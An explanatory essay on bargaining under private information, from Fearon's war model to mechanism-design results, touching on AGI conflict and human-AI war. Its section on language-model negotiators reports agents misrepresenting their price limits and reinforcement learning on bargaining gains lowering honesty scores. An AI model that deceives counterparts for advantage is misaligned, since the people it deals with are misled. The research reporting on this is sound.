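# Estimating a rival's power and making credible commitments between agents that cannot inspect each other's code

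## The basic model of a dispute between opaque agents

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a dispute is a negotiation that either side can abandon to fight. Two agents want the same thing. They can agree to divide it, or they can fight, in which case the winner takes all of it and both sides suffer losses from the fighting. Political scientists use this model to explain wars between states, and legal scholars use a closely related one to explain why some lawsuits go to trial when the parties could have settled. An agent is anything that prefers some outcomes to others and chooses accordingly, so it can be a state, a company or a computer program.

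The agents here are opaque to each other, meaning that neither can directly observe the other's capabilities or how it makes decisions. This matters because a sensible offer depends on what would happen if talks broke down, and each side knows things about this that the other does not. It is easiest to assume at first that both sides know all the relevant facts, work out which agreements are better than fighting, and then drop that assumption.

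### The bargaining range

Two agents, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, which is A's power. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins. A's war value, which is what it expects to get from fighting, is therefore p − cA. B wins with probability 1 − p, so its war value is 1 − p − cB.

Now suppose they settle, with a share x for A and the remaining 1 − x for B. A does better than by fighting if x is more than p − cA. B does better if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + cB. Any share for A between p − cA and p + cB thus beats a fight for both of them, and these shares make up the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, exactly what the two would burn by fighting. So long as fighting costs each of them something, there is a range. (Where one end would fall below 0 or above 1, the range stops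 at the edge of the prize.)

This derivation comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). In his example, two players dispute $100. War would cost each player $20 and give each an even chance of winning the $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each player, so any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off than war.

The cost terms measure the cost of fighting relative to the value of the prize. An army that expects to lose a thousand soldiers has a high relative cost if it is fighting over a sandbar and a low one if it is fighting over its capital. An agent with a low relative cost has high resolve, meaning it is willing to fight for what is at stake.

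The result depends on three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers particularly strong. The agents must know that there is some true probability p, even if they disagree about its value. They must not enjoy gambling with the prize. And the prize must be divisible enough that some share within the range is available.

The assumption about gambling looks safe for heads of state. An agent that dislikes risk finds a settlement even more attractive, which widens the range. An agent that loves risk may prefer gambling for everything to getting half for certain. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. But this point concerns people who want to keep the territory and power they have, and it may not apply to agents with a different origin. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists preferences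 that would shrink the range in disputes involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. One is spite, which leads an agent to count its rival's losses as partial compensation for its own. Clifton suggests that rewarding AI systems in training for beating their opponents, rather than for doing well in absolute terms, could select for spite.

The assumption that the prize is divisible has the most obvious counterexamples, such as a throne, which only one prince can occupy. Fearon replies that agents can usually make such a prize divisible by adding money, linking it to another issue, or drawing lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. He accepts indivisibility as a logically possible cause of war but finds it unconvincing in practice. Clifton points out that the loser of a draw can still fight. A lottery therefore avoids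 a fight only between agents that can bind themselves to respect the result.

### A strong rival or a weak one

A challenger and a rival dispute a prize worth 100. A fight costs each of them 20. The rival is either strong, with an 80% chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 40% chance. Only the rival knows which it is.

| | Strong rival | Weak rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning | 80% | 40% |
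| Rival's war value | 60 | 20 |
| Challenger's war value | 0 | 40 |
| Bargaining range for the rival's share | 60 to 100 | 20 to 60 |
| Rival's share if they split the gain from peace evenly | 80 | 40 |

The strong rival expects to gain 80 from a fight and lose 20 by fighting, so it will accept no less than 60. The challenger expects to gain 20 and lose 20 in the same fight, so it would rather concede almost everything than fight. Against a weak rival, the challenger expects a net gain of 40 from fighting, so it will concede at most 60.

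The last row of the table assumes that the two sides evenly split the 40 they would otherwise spend on fighting. Each side gets its war value plus half of that saving, so the strong rival gets 60 + 20 and the weak one 20 + 20. The range contains the agreements that are better than a fight for both sides, but the model does not determine which of them the agents will choose. If the challenger could make a single final demand with full knowledge of the rival's strength, it would keep the entire saving and leave a strong rival with 60 or a weak one with 20. The even split is a convenient benchmark for what each rival might hope to get from a fair negotiation.

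The two ranges overlap only at 60. There, a strong rival gains nothing by settling, and neither does a challenger facing a weak rival. No single division leaves both sides strictly better off than a fight in both cases, so the challenger has to form some view about which rival it faces.

### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

The challenger's best offer depends on what it believes about the rival, but forming that view is difficult because the rival's best reply may depend on what it thinks the challenger believes. The challenger should then consider what the rival thinks about that, and so on without end. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of such games until then, and found a way to avoid it.

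His device is an imaginary lottery, held before the game begins, that assigns each player a type. A player's type consists of the private facts about its resources, what it wants, and what it knows about the others. All players know the odds, but each sees only its own draw. In the running example, the rival has two possible types, strong and weak, and the challenger knows how likely each is but not which one was drawn. One set of odds thus replaces the endless chain of guesses about guesses. These odds are the challenger's prior belief, which it holds before it has seen the rival do anything.

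Once the rival acts, the challenger revises its belief by Bayes' rule, which weighs each type by how likely that type was to act that way. Suppose the challenger initially thinks the two types are equally likely, and that 60 in 100 strong rivals hold large military exercises but only 20 in 100 weak ones do. Among 100 rivals of each type, 80 would hold exercises, and 60 of those would be strong. A challenger that sees an exercise should therefore raise its probability that the rival is strong from 50% to 75%, and its estimate of the rival's chance of winning from 60% to 70%. If both types held exercises equally often, seeing one should not change the challenger's beliefs.

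An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Harsanyi and the other 1994 economics laureates adds the condition that all players have correct expectations of each other's strategy. When types are private, a plan must specify what each type would do. Every type must do the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from the plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In a separating equilibrium, strong and weak rivals act differently, so the challenger learns the rival's type by watching, while in a pooling equilibrium they act alike and the challenger learns nothing.

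For states, the theory of types seems to fit beliefs about resolve better than beliefs about power. The shared lottery implies that two rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate of who would win, so any disagreement must come from something only one of them knows. Fearon adopts this standard but notes that if private information about military strength mattered much, leaders who met unexpected firmness should have concluded that the enemy was probably stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He took this as a hint that disagreements about strength may owe more to bounded rationality, the limited ability of real analysts to work through a complicated problem, than to private information.

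### What opacity hides

Opaque agents cannot see each other's power, resolve or decision rules. An agent that learns one of these may still not know the others.

Suppose the challenger learns that its rival is weak, with a 40% chance of winning, but not how much a fight would cost the rival. If fighting costs the rival 20, its war value is 20 and it will accept an offer of 25. If fighting costs it only 5, its war value is 35 and it will fight rather than accept 25. The challenger also cannot infer the rival's power from its cost of fighting. In the running example, the challenger knows that a fight costs the rival 20, but an offer of 40 is twice what a weak rival could expect from fighting and far too little for a strong one.

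Now suppose the challenger knows the rival's strength and its cost of fighting. The rival is weak, a fight would cost it 20, and its bargaining range runs from 20 to 60. The challenger offers 40, the midpoint of that range. A rival that accepts any offer better than fighting will take it, but an equally strong rival with the same costs will fight if it has bound itself in advance to refuse anything under 50. Knowing only the rival's rule for accepting offers is not enough either, because a strong rival and a weak one may both accept anything better than fighting, and the challenger still cannot tell whether the rival will accept 40.

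Clifton treats fights of this last kind as a separate cause of conflict, called miscoordination. Two agents that are each unsure what the other has committed to may each find it worthwhile to commit to a narrow set of demands, and those demands may be incompatible. The standard theory handles this case less well than hidden power and hidden costs, which Harsanyi's types can represent. In equilibrium, as defined earlier, each player correctly expects what every type of its opponent would do. An agent that does not know its rival's rule lacks that expectation, so a fight can break out even where a peaceful equilibrium exists. Programs that read each other's code could remove this uncertainty, but DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that research on such programs had largely neglected private information.

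In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems and expects information failures to be especially likely. People have difficulty measuring AI systems' capabilities, which obscures the systems' power, and interpreting how they work, which obscures their decision rules. He adds that AI systems and humans may analyse the same information differently, which would undercut the assumption that shared evidence leads to shared estimates.

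### Fearon's puzzle

A fight in the running example destroys 40 out of 100. Both agents know this in advance. Why would they not settle?

Two agents can both expect to profit from fighting and still do better by agreeing. Against a weak rival, the challenger's war value is 40 and the rival's is 20, so each would rather fight than get nothing. But they have 100 to divide and their war values add up to only 60, so some divisions would leave both better off than war. Fearon argues that much of the writing on war explained why fighting might look attractive but not why no agreement looked better. He has the same complaint about the view that wars happen because no world government exists to stop them. The absence of a government explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose something so wasteful.

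Disagreement about power looks like a more promising explanation for fighting, but it leaves open what prevents the two sides from telling each other the truth. If each player in Fearon's $100 example felt sure of winning, each would hold out for at least $80, and no split could satisfy both. But rational players would see that they cannot both be right, so each would have reason to wonder what the other knows. Both could gain by pooling their information and finding the range of splits they prefer to fighting.

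Fearon finds essentially two answers. One is that agents have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If the challenger would concede 80 to a strong rival and 40 to a weak one, a weak rival gains 40 by passing for strong. The challenger knows this, so it learns nothing from a bare claim to be strong, even a true one. In July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Explaining why the remaining uncertainty can lead to a fight takes a further argument.

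Fearon illustrates disagreement about relative power with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at one half if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, and most historians agree that its government would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

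The other answer is that agents may be unable to commit to an agreement, even when neither has any secrets. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both know that peace is better than a gunfight, but without a sheriff, neither can make a credible promise, one that the other has good reason to believe, to leave the other alone. A similar problem arises when one side is about to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to demand more later.

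States always have secrets and never have a higher authority to police them, so these conditions alone cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a treaty. Fearon raises this objection himself and concedes it. He argues that the mechanism still has to come first, because only a worked-out model of it can show which quantities, such as the cost of fighting relative to the stakes, push a particular dispute toward war or a treaty.

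## Bargaining when a rival's strength is unknown

A challenger that learns nothing from its rival's claims has to make an offer without knowing whether the rival is strong or weak. If it offers enough to satisfy a strong rival, it gives a weak one more than necessary, but if it offers only what a weak rival would accept, a strong one will fight. A challenger that cares only about its own share may prefer to risk a fight, even though both sides know that fighting would waste part of the prize.

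### The risky offer

Suppose the challenger in the running example can make one offer, which the rival must accept or fight over. A strong rival expects 60 from fighting and a weak one expects 20. Assume that a rival accepts an offer equal to what it expects from fighting.

Only two offers make sense. An offer of 60 satisfies both types and leaves the challenger with 40. An offer of 20 leaves the challenger with 80 if the rival is weak, but a strong rival will fight, and the challenger's war value against it is 0. If the offer is between 20 and 60, a strong rival still fights and a weak one gets more than necessary. An offer above 60 gives both types more than necessary, and both fight if the offer is below 20.

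| | Offer 60 | Offer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's result if the rival is weak | 40 | 80 |
| Challenger's result if the rival is strong | 40 | 0, after a fight |
| Challenger's average if 30% of rivals are strong | 40 | 56 |
| Chance of a fight if 30% of rivals are strong | 0% | 30% |

Let q be the probability that the rival is strong. The risky offer of 20 earns the challenger 80(1 − q) on average. If q is below one half, this is more than the 40 it expects from the safe offer. At q = 0.3, the challenger expects 56 from the risky offer, so it makes that offer, and a fight follows 30% of the time.

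The gamble raises the challenger's average result by 16 and lowers the rival's by 28, from 60 to 32. The remaining 12 is the average waste, from a 30% chance of wasting 40. The rival loses only if it is weak, because it then gets 20 instead of the 60 a safe offer would have given it. A strong rival gets 60 whether it settles or fights.

The risky offer is more attractive when fighting costs less. If a fight costs each side c, the risky offer is better whenever q, the probability that the rival is strong, is below 20/(20 + c). With a cost of 20 each, the threshold is one half. With a cost of 5 each, it rises to four fifths, so the challenger will take the risk even when the rival is probably strong. A lower cost reduces what the challenger loses if the offer is refused. It also means a safe offer must be larger, because a strong rival demands more when fighting costs it less.

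Fearon describes the same trade-off between states. In his model, one state seizes some territory and the other either accepts the loss or goes to war. Taking more territory benefits the first state more if the other accepts the loss, but it also makes war more likely. He shows that under broad conditions the first state's best choice carries some risk of war, as long as it cannot learn what the other state knows and war would not harm it too much.

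### Why talking does not remove the risk

The challenger would gain from learning its rival's true strength. It would then keep 40 against a strong rival and 80 against a weak one, for an average of 68 at q = 0.3. That is 12 more than it gets by gambling.

But a weak rival has no reason to answer honestly. If the challenger offered 60 to a rival that claimed to be strong and 20 to one that admitted to being weak, both types would claim to be strong. Fearon proves more generally that if making an announcement does not itself change the rival's payoff, and the challenger does not choose its demand at random, then in equilibrium the challenger makes the same demand whatever the rival announces, and the risk of war is the same as if the rival had said nothing.

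If only strong rivals refuse an offer of 20, a challenger whose offer is refused knows that its rival is strong. It now expects 0 from fighting and could keep 40 by offering 60, so it would like to make a second offer. But a weak rival that expected a better second offer would refuse the first one too, and a refusal would no longer show that the rival was strong. The offer of 20 works only if it is final, which means the challenger must be prepared to fight a rival it has just learned is strong.

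A claim of strength is informative only if a weak rival would lose more than it gained by making the same claim, or if the claim comes with evidence that a weak rival could not produce.

### What any bargaining procedure can achieve

Instead of making a single final offer, agents could exchange counteroffers, bring in a mediator or talk for months, and one of these procedures might avoid the fight. Researchers can't easily settle this by studying procedures one at a time, because small changes in the rules can overturn a result. In one standard model, for example, a state that makes a proposal cannot go to war in the same round. The political scientists Leventoğlu and Tarar found that removing this restriction made peaceful equilibria possible.

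A real crisis has no official rules about who speaks first or when either side may attack. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay therefore asked which outcomes are possible under any procedure. They used mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies which outcomes different rules can produce.

Their main tool is the revelation principle, from a 1979 result by the economist Roger Myerson. For any procedure and any equilibrium of it, suppose each agent instead reports its type privately to a neutral operator, who plays the original procedure for both agents as the reported types would have played it. Lying to the operator has the same effect as imitating another type in the original procedure. No agent could gain from such imitation in the original equilibrium, so honest reporting is also an equilibrium and leads to the same outcomes. To show that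 no procedure can produce some outcome, it is therefore enough to show that no honest-reporting scheme can.

The risky offer is easy to put in this form. A rival that reports being weak gets a settlement of 20, and a rival that reports being strong gets a fight. A strong rival earns 60 by telling the truth and 20 by posing as weak. A weak rival has nothing to gain by lying, because claiming to be strong leads to a fight, which also earns it 20.

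Fey and Ramsay add the condition that agreements must be voluntary. Each side must always have some move that guarantees it either a fight or a settlement at least as good as a fight. In much of mechanism design, an agent decides whether to take part before it knows the final terms, and then has to honour them. States have no court to hold them to a deal, so Fey and Ramsay let either side reject the terms after seeing them. A proposed settlement may contain clues about the other side, and each agent considers these when deciding whether fighting would be better.

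They then look for an always peaceful equilibrium, one in which no possible pair of types ever fights. An agent's strength changes what it gets from a fight but not how much it values a given settlement. If no report ever leads to a fight, strong and weak agents will both make whichever report brings the largest average share, so they will report honestly only if every report brings the same average share. A procedure that guarantees peace must therefore give weak and strong agents the same average share, and that share must be large enough that a strong agent would accept it rather than fight.

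### Unknown costs and unknown power

Whether such a payment is affordable depends on what the agents do not know. Suppose both know that the rival would win 80% of the time, but neither knows how much a fight would cost the other. An arbitrator could propose 80 for the rival and 20 for the challenger. The rival's war value is 80 minus its cost of fighting, and the challenger's is 20 minus its own cost, so both should accept the proposal whatever those costs are.

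This works for any known p. Each agent receives what it would win on average in a fight and avoids the cost of fighting. Fey and Ramsay show that if either side's costs could be as low as zero, a procedure that guarantees peace must give every type this same share on average. An agent that can fight at no cost needs a share at least equal to its probability of winning, and the minimum shares of two such agents add up to the whole prize. A more resolved agent can therefore expect to do better than a less resolved one only if there is some risk of war.

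Agents may not use a peaceful procedure even when one exists. Suppose again that the rival would win 80% of the time, and that its cost of fighting is equally likely to be 5 or 40. The challenger's own cost is 20. Either type of rival would accept an offer of 75, which leaves the challenger 25. Only the high-cost rival would accept an offer of 40, which leaves the challenger 60 if the rival accepts and 0 if it fights, for an average of 30. A challenger that can make a final offer will therefore offer 40 and risk a fight, even though both sides agree on each other's chances of winning.

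When power is unknown, an arbitrator has no agreed p to propose. In the running example, at q = 0.3, the challenger has a 60% chance of beating a weak rival and a 20% chance of beating a strong one, which averages to 48%. A strong rival knows that its own chance of winning is 80%. The table gives the smallest share each of them would accept instead of fighting.

| | Fighting costs 20 each | Fighting costs 10 each |
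|---|---|---|
| Strong rival's minimum | 60 | 70 |
| Challenger's minimum, on average | 28 | 38 |
| Total | 88 | 108 |

When fighting costs each side 20, the two minimums add up to less than the prize. An arbitrator could propose any fixed share between 60 and 72 for the rival without asking how strong it is, and both sides would always accept. The 30% risk of a fight in the running example therefore comes from letting the challenger make a final offer. When fighting costs each side 10, the minimums add up to more than the prize, and no procedure can guarantee peace. A weak rival would accept less than 70, but a procedure that guaranteed peace would have to give it the same average share as a strong one.

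The general condition allows both sides to have private information about their strength. Let PA be the chance of winning that the strongest possible type of A would have against B, averaged over all the types that B might be. Let PB be the same figure for the strongest type of B. If

cA + cB < PA + PB − 1,

then no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace. If the total cost is equal to the right-hand side or greater, at least one procedure can. The proof adds up the minimums as in the table. A's strongest type needs at least PA − cA and B's needs at least PB − cB, and the two together cannot receive more than 1. In the running example the right-hand side is 0.48 + 0.80 − 1, or 28 on the scale of 100.

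The theorem shows that some risk of war remains but doesn't estimate its size. It also doesn't imply that high costs make every procedure safe. Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a model by the political scientist William Reed, in which an uninformed state makes a final offer. Suppose the challenger's chance of winning could be anything from 20% to 60%, with every value equally likely. Some procedure can then guarantee peace if the total cost of fighting is at least 20. But the total cost must be at least 40 before a challenger making a final offer will choose one that every rival accepts. If the cost is between 20 and 40, a better procedure could remove the risk, but the challenger would do worse by agreeing to it.

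An outsider can make up the shortfall. With fighting costs of 10 each in the running example, the two sides need 108 and have only 100, so a third party that added 8 to any peaceful settlement would make it possible to guarantee peace. In general, the subsidy must be at least PA + PB − 1 − (cA + cB). Fey and Ramsay suggest that an international organisation or a superpower might pay it, but note that the subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize when the costs of fighting are very low.

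Two historical cases illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty. In the 1930s, British officials had fairly good information about German armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go to get what he wanted. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. By Fey and Ramsay's reasoning, a procedure that guarantees peace is possible in principle in a case like the first, but in a case like the second, whether one is possible depends on the cost of fighting.

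### What strength earns

Strength still benefits an agent in these models, but an agent can profit from being stronger than its rival believes only where war is possible. Banks studied the simpler case where only one side has private information. According to Fey and Ramsay, his 1990 result shows that in every equilibrium of every bargaining game, a stronger informed country gets a peaceful settlement at least as good as a weaker one would.

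Only part of this carries over when both sides have private information. Fey and Ramsay show that a stronger type never expects to do worse overall than a weaker one, but their results do not guarantee that it gets a better settlement when it settles. Its advantage may come from the fights it is willing to enter. When the costs of fighting are unknown, an agent with lower costs expects to do at least as well as one with higher costs and faces at least as great a risk of war. When power is unknown, any types that never fight are the weakest and any that always fight are the strongest, but the risk of war need not rise steadily with strength for the types in between.

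These results assume that a fight ends the dispute. In reality, opponents can fight for a while, learn from the outcome and return to negotiation. Fey and Ramsay argue that their main conclusions still hold in this case, with some adjustment for accumulated costs.

### Can mutual optimism cause a war?

In *The Causes of War*, the historian Geoffrey Blainey proposed a simpler account of how uncertainty about power leads to war: "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." If both sides expect to win, which political scientists call mutual optimism, neither will accept the modest share the other thinks it deserves.

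Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, and fighting would cost them cA and cB. A wants at least p − cA and B wants at least r − cB, so they will see no acceptable settlement if p + r exceeds 1 by more than cA + cB. This can happen even when only one side thinks it is the favourite. If fighting costs each side 2 out of 100, estimates of 45% and 60% rule out a deal because they exceed 100% by 5 points, more than the total cost of 4.

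It is hard to explain how rational agents could hold such estimates. Blainey's explanation was largely psychological. He thought nations were caught up in moods that had little basis in fact. Harsanyi's theory of types offers a rational explanation, which is that agents disagree because they have different private information. But in 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two rational agents start with the same prior, and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on. An agent that hears a rival's confident estimate should conclude that the rival knows something it doesn't, and revise its own estimate.

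Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), extend this reasoning from what agents announce to what they do. They illustrate it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll one die and see only their own result. They decide at the same time whether to compare dice. If both agree, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each player also pays a fee of less than one sixth. If either declines, nothing happens.

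A player who ignores what the other's decision implies would agree to play with a 4, 5 or 6. Suppose Alice has a 4. The game takes place only if Bob also agrees, and he will decline with a 3 or less. Alice can therefore tie at best and would still have to pay the fee, so she should decline. Bob reasons the same way, so both will now play only with a 5 or 6. But then a player with a 5 can tie at best, so both decline with a 5 too. A player with a 6 knows that the other will agree only with a 6, which would be a tie, so neither ever plays.

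War has the same structure if both sides must consent to it. When a well-prepared army finds its opponent equally willing to fight, it should suspect that it has overestimated itself or underestimated the opponent. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational agents under two main conditions: war happens only if both sides stand firm, and either side can choose a settlement procedure instead. They do not claim that all crises meet these conditions. They studied situations in which war could not happen without mutual optimism in order to isolate it from other causes.

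Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that these conditions assume away the problem. In their online appendix, they attribute the peaceful result to two features of the model: either side can impose peace on its own, and nothing the two sides do during the crisis affects the terms of the settlement. They find both implausible and show that relaxing either one allows war when the agents are optimistic enough. They argue that standard models already explain how optimism leads to war, through the gamble on a low offer and costly signalling.

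The objection has merit, because most aggressors do not need their victim's consent. If Alice could force Bob to compare dice, she would do so with a 6 and win five times out of six. But Bob may be holding a 2 and not want to play, in which case only Alice is optimistic. In a later draft, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) similarly find that when either side can start a war alone, war can occur without mutual optimism and mutual optimism can occur without war.

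The running example partly supports both sides of this dispute. At q = 0.3, the challenger puts its own chance of winning at 48%, and a strong rival puts its own at 80%. These estimates add up to more than 100%, but a fight costs 40 in total, so both would still prefer giving the rival a share of 65 to fighting. They fight because the challenger offers only 20. So a fight can happen even when the two sides don't disagree enough to rule out every settlement. But the challenger's optimism does increase the risk of war, because it makes the low offer only when it thinks the rival is probably weak, and would not make it if q were above one half.

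### Agents that reason differently from the same facts

Aumann's theorem and the standard models assume that agents share a prior. Real analysts with the same information about weapons, tactics and morale might still disagree about who would win. Fearon attributes such disagreement to bounded rationality and so excludes it from his fully rational explanations for war, but he considers it entirely plausible.

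When a disagreement comes from private information, the two sides can in principle remove it by revealing what they know. When it comes from different ways of reasoning, they can share every fact and still expect different results. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and fighting would cost each side 10. The challenger thinks it would win 60% of the time, so it wants at least 50. The rival thinks it would win 70% of the time, so it wants at least 60. They cannot agree because these demands add up to more than 100, even though neither side is hiding anything. Different ways of reasoning also make unknown costs harder to deal with, because the peaceful offer in that case relies on both sides accepting the same value of p, the probability of winning.

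However, imperfect reasoning does not always make wars of mutual optimism possible again. Fey and Ramsay extend their 2007 result to decision-makers who sometimes ignore information or take it at face value, and find that such wars still cannot occur under their other assumptions. They also identify the minimum requirements on the agents' reasoning for this to hold, and show that errors in processing information are equivalent to having different priors. Goldstein is concerned that people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently. Such a difference is therefore a reason to expect more failed bargains only if it prevents each side from learning from the other's willingness to fight.

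### Language models bargaining over a price

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied bargaining with private information by having language model agents haggle over groceries and other cheap goods. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller had a minimum. These limits correspond to the least that a rival in the running example would accept. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, the sale took place at the midpoint. If they never agreed, both earned nothing.

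The researchers tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, with each model playing both buyer and seller. In some trials both agents knew both price limits. In others, one or both agents knew only their own limit and the range from which the other's was drawn. Ten products, four arrangements of information and eight repetitions gave 320 trials per model.

The agents reached deals in 97.5% to 100% of negotiations. This is weak evidence about the danger of private information, because the experiment made agreement easy and gave the agents no way to fight. The seller's minimum for a kilogram of rice, for example, was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum was always between $2.10 and $3.00. A price of $2.10 was therefore acceptable to every possible pair, much as a fixed division prevents a fight when fighting is harmful enough.

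In all five models, the less informed agent captured most of the gain from trade, whereas theory predicts that the better informed agent should. The buyer took between 58% and 70% of the gain when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller took between 62% and 68% when only the buyer knew both. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices and the informed ones made concessions towards them. These models evidently differ from the ideal bargainers of the theory, so equilibrium predictions may be a poor guide to their behaviour.

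The agents acted on the incentive to misrepresent. GPT-5.2, one of the five models tested, also judged the agents' honesty on a scale where 0 meant an outright lie, 1 meant misleading claims and 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone. When one agent knew more than the other, the informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. In one negotiation, a seller whose true minimum for a loaf of bread was $1.32 insisted it could not go below $2.30, and sold at that price.

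The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was the agent's share of the gain from trade, or zero if the negotiation failed, with no bonus for deception. They tried two training methods and compared the results with the untrained model on the same scenarios. In the conditions they had trained for, buyers pushed prices down by about 45% of the available gain, and their honesty scores fell by about 0.35. Under one method, sellers raised prices by 35% of the gain and their honesty scores fell by 0.44. Under the other, they raised prices by 47% and their honesty scores fell by 0.72.

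The sellers that raised prices more also lost more sales. Their deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others, and when they did sell, the average price was above the buyer's maximum. This resembles the challenger's gamble, in which a harder demand gains more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. A single model trained to play both roles against itself also closed fewer deals. In one condition with an uninformed seller, the share of the possible gain that the two agents realised together fell from 90% before training to 83% after it.

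The fall in honesty is harder to interpret. The training used one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a single AI judge gave the scores. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that training changed the prices more than the language. In their example of a salt sale, the trained and untrained sellers opened with almost identical pleasantries about a fair price. The trained seller asked for $7.00, more than the buyer's limit of $6.17, and scored 0 for honesty, while the untrained seller asked for $5.50 and scored 2. The lower scores may partly reflect harder bargaining rather than more false statements.

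## Estimating a rival's strength from outside

The challenger in the running example knows the odds that its rival is strong. A real challenger has to estimate those odds from what it can see, such as published figures on the rival's forces, the rival's record in earlier fights, or its response to a small attack. All of this evidence can be misleading, sometimes because the rival has deliberately made it so.

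### What there is to estimate

To bargain, the challenger needs to know the rival's chance of winning this particular fight. A count of ships or soldiers is only a clue to that, because a large navy adds little in a dispute over a mountain pass, and an army that would beat one neighbour may lose to another. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook on conflict research, starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, which says that A has power over B if A can get B to do what B otherwise would not. Measuring power in this sense would require knowing what B would have done if A had left it alone. Researchers can almost never observe that, so most count resources instead.

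A rival may also not use all of its resources. In *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*, Kenkel and Ramsay argue that a coalition's power depends on how much effort its members make as well as on what they own. Each member would like the others to bear the losses, so adding up the members' resources gives the wrong estimate of the coalition's power.

A modest error in the estimate can cause a fight. Suppose a strong rival has an 80% chance of winning, but the challenger puts it at 70%. If fighting would cost the rival 20, the challenger concludes that the rival will accept 50. But the rival will accept no less than 60, so the two fight even though the challenger wanted to settle.

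### Proxies built from public figures

Researchers usually estimate a country's power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability, which averages the country's share of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. To compare two countries, they divide one country's score by the sum of both, which gives the capability ratio. If one country has a score of 0.12 and the other 0.04, the ratio is 0.75. The six shares have equal weight, and nobody chose those weights by checking which countries win, so the formula doesn't justify reading 0.75 as a 75% chance of winning.

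In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the capability ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes between states. They then used machine learning on the same underlying data to find the combination of components that best predicted past outcomes. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score estimates the chance that one country would beat another. It predicts outcomes better than the ratio by an order of magnitude.

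That is a large improvement on a very low base. If the ratio removed 1% of a guesser's error, for example, a measure ten times better would still leave 90% of it. The comparison shows that the standard formula wastes much of the information in the variables it combines, but not that anyone can tell a state's chance of winning from public statistics.

Carroll and Kenkel also reran 18 studies that had used the standard measure to control for power in pairs of countries. Their score usually fitted the data better, including data held back from the fitting. When they used it to replicate a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues, they overturned one of its conclusions, finding that conflict is always most likely when the state that gets the least from the existing arrangement holds most of the power. The bargaining model gives a reason to expect this, because such a state has the most to gain by fighting.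 Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2023), in *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, report a similar pattern within countries. They trained a measure of ethnic groups' military power on the outcomes of civil conflicts in Africa and the Middle East, and found that an imbalance between a group's military and political power helps to explain whether it fights.

The choice of measure matters to a challenger deciding between an offer of 20 and an offer of 60, who needs an actual probability. Two measures can rank countries in nearly the same order while implying very different probabilities. *The Balance of Power and War* notes that the available measures correlate strongly with one another, so swapping them is unlikely to make a massive difference to most research. That may be true of studies that only need to rank countries roughly.

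A more direct challenge comes from *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013), which compared wealth, democracy and military capability as explanations for victory in wars between states. It found that relative military capability was the strongest and most consistent predictor. The two findings are compatible, because militarised disputes include threats and shows of force that never lead to battle, and the outcome of a threat depends heavily on resolve. The outcome of a war is closer to what p describes, so the capability ratio may be a somewhat better guide to p than its record in disputes suggests.

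Even an excellent public measure of strength would not solve the bargaining problem. Both sides could look it up and start from the same odds, but the rival would still know things about itself that the measure left out. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that forecasters face a similar limit. If war requires uncertainty, they may become good at predicting which states will have a crisis, but they will probably do little better than chance at predicting which crises will become wars. To learn what the public measure leaves out, the challenger has to get the rival to do something.

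### The value of a probe

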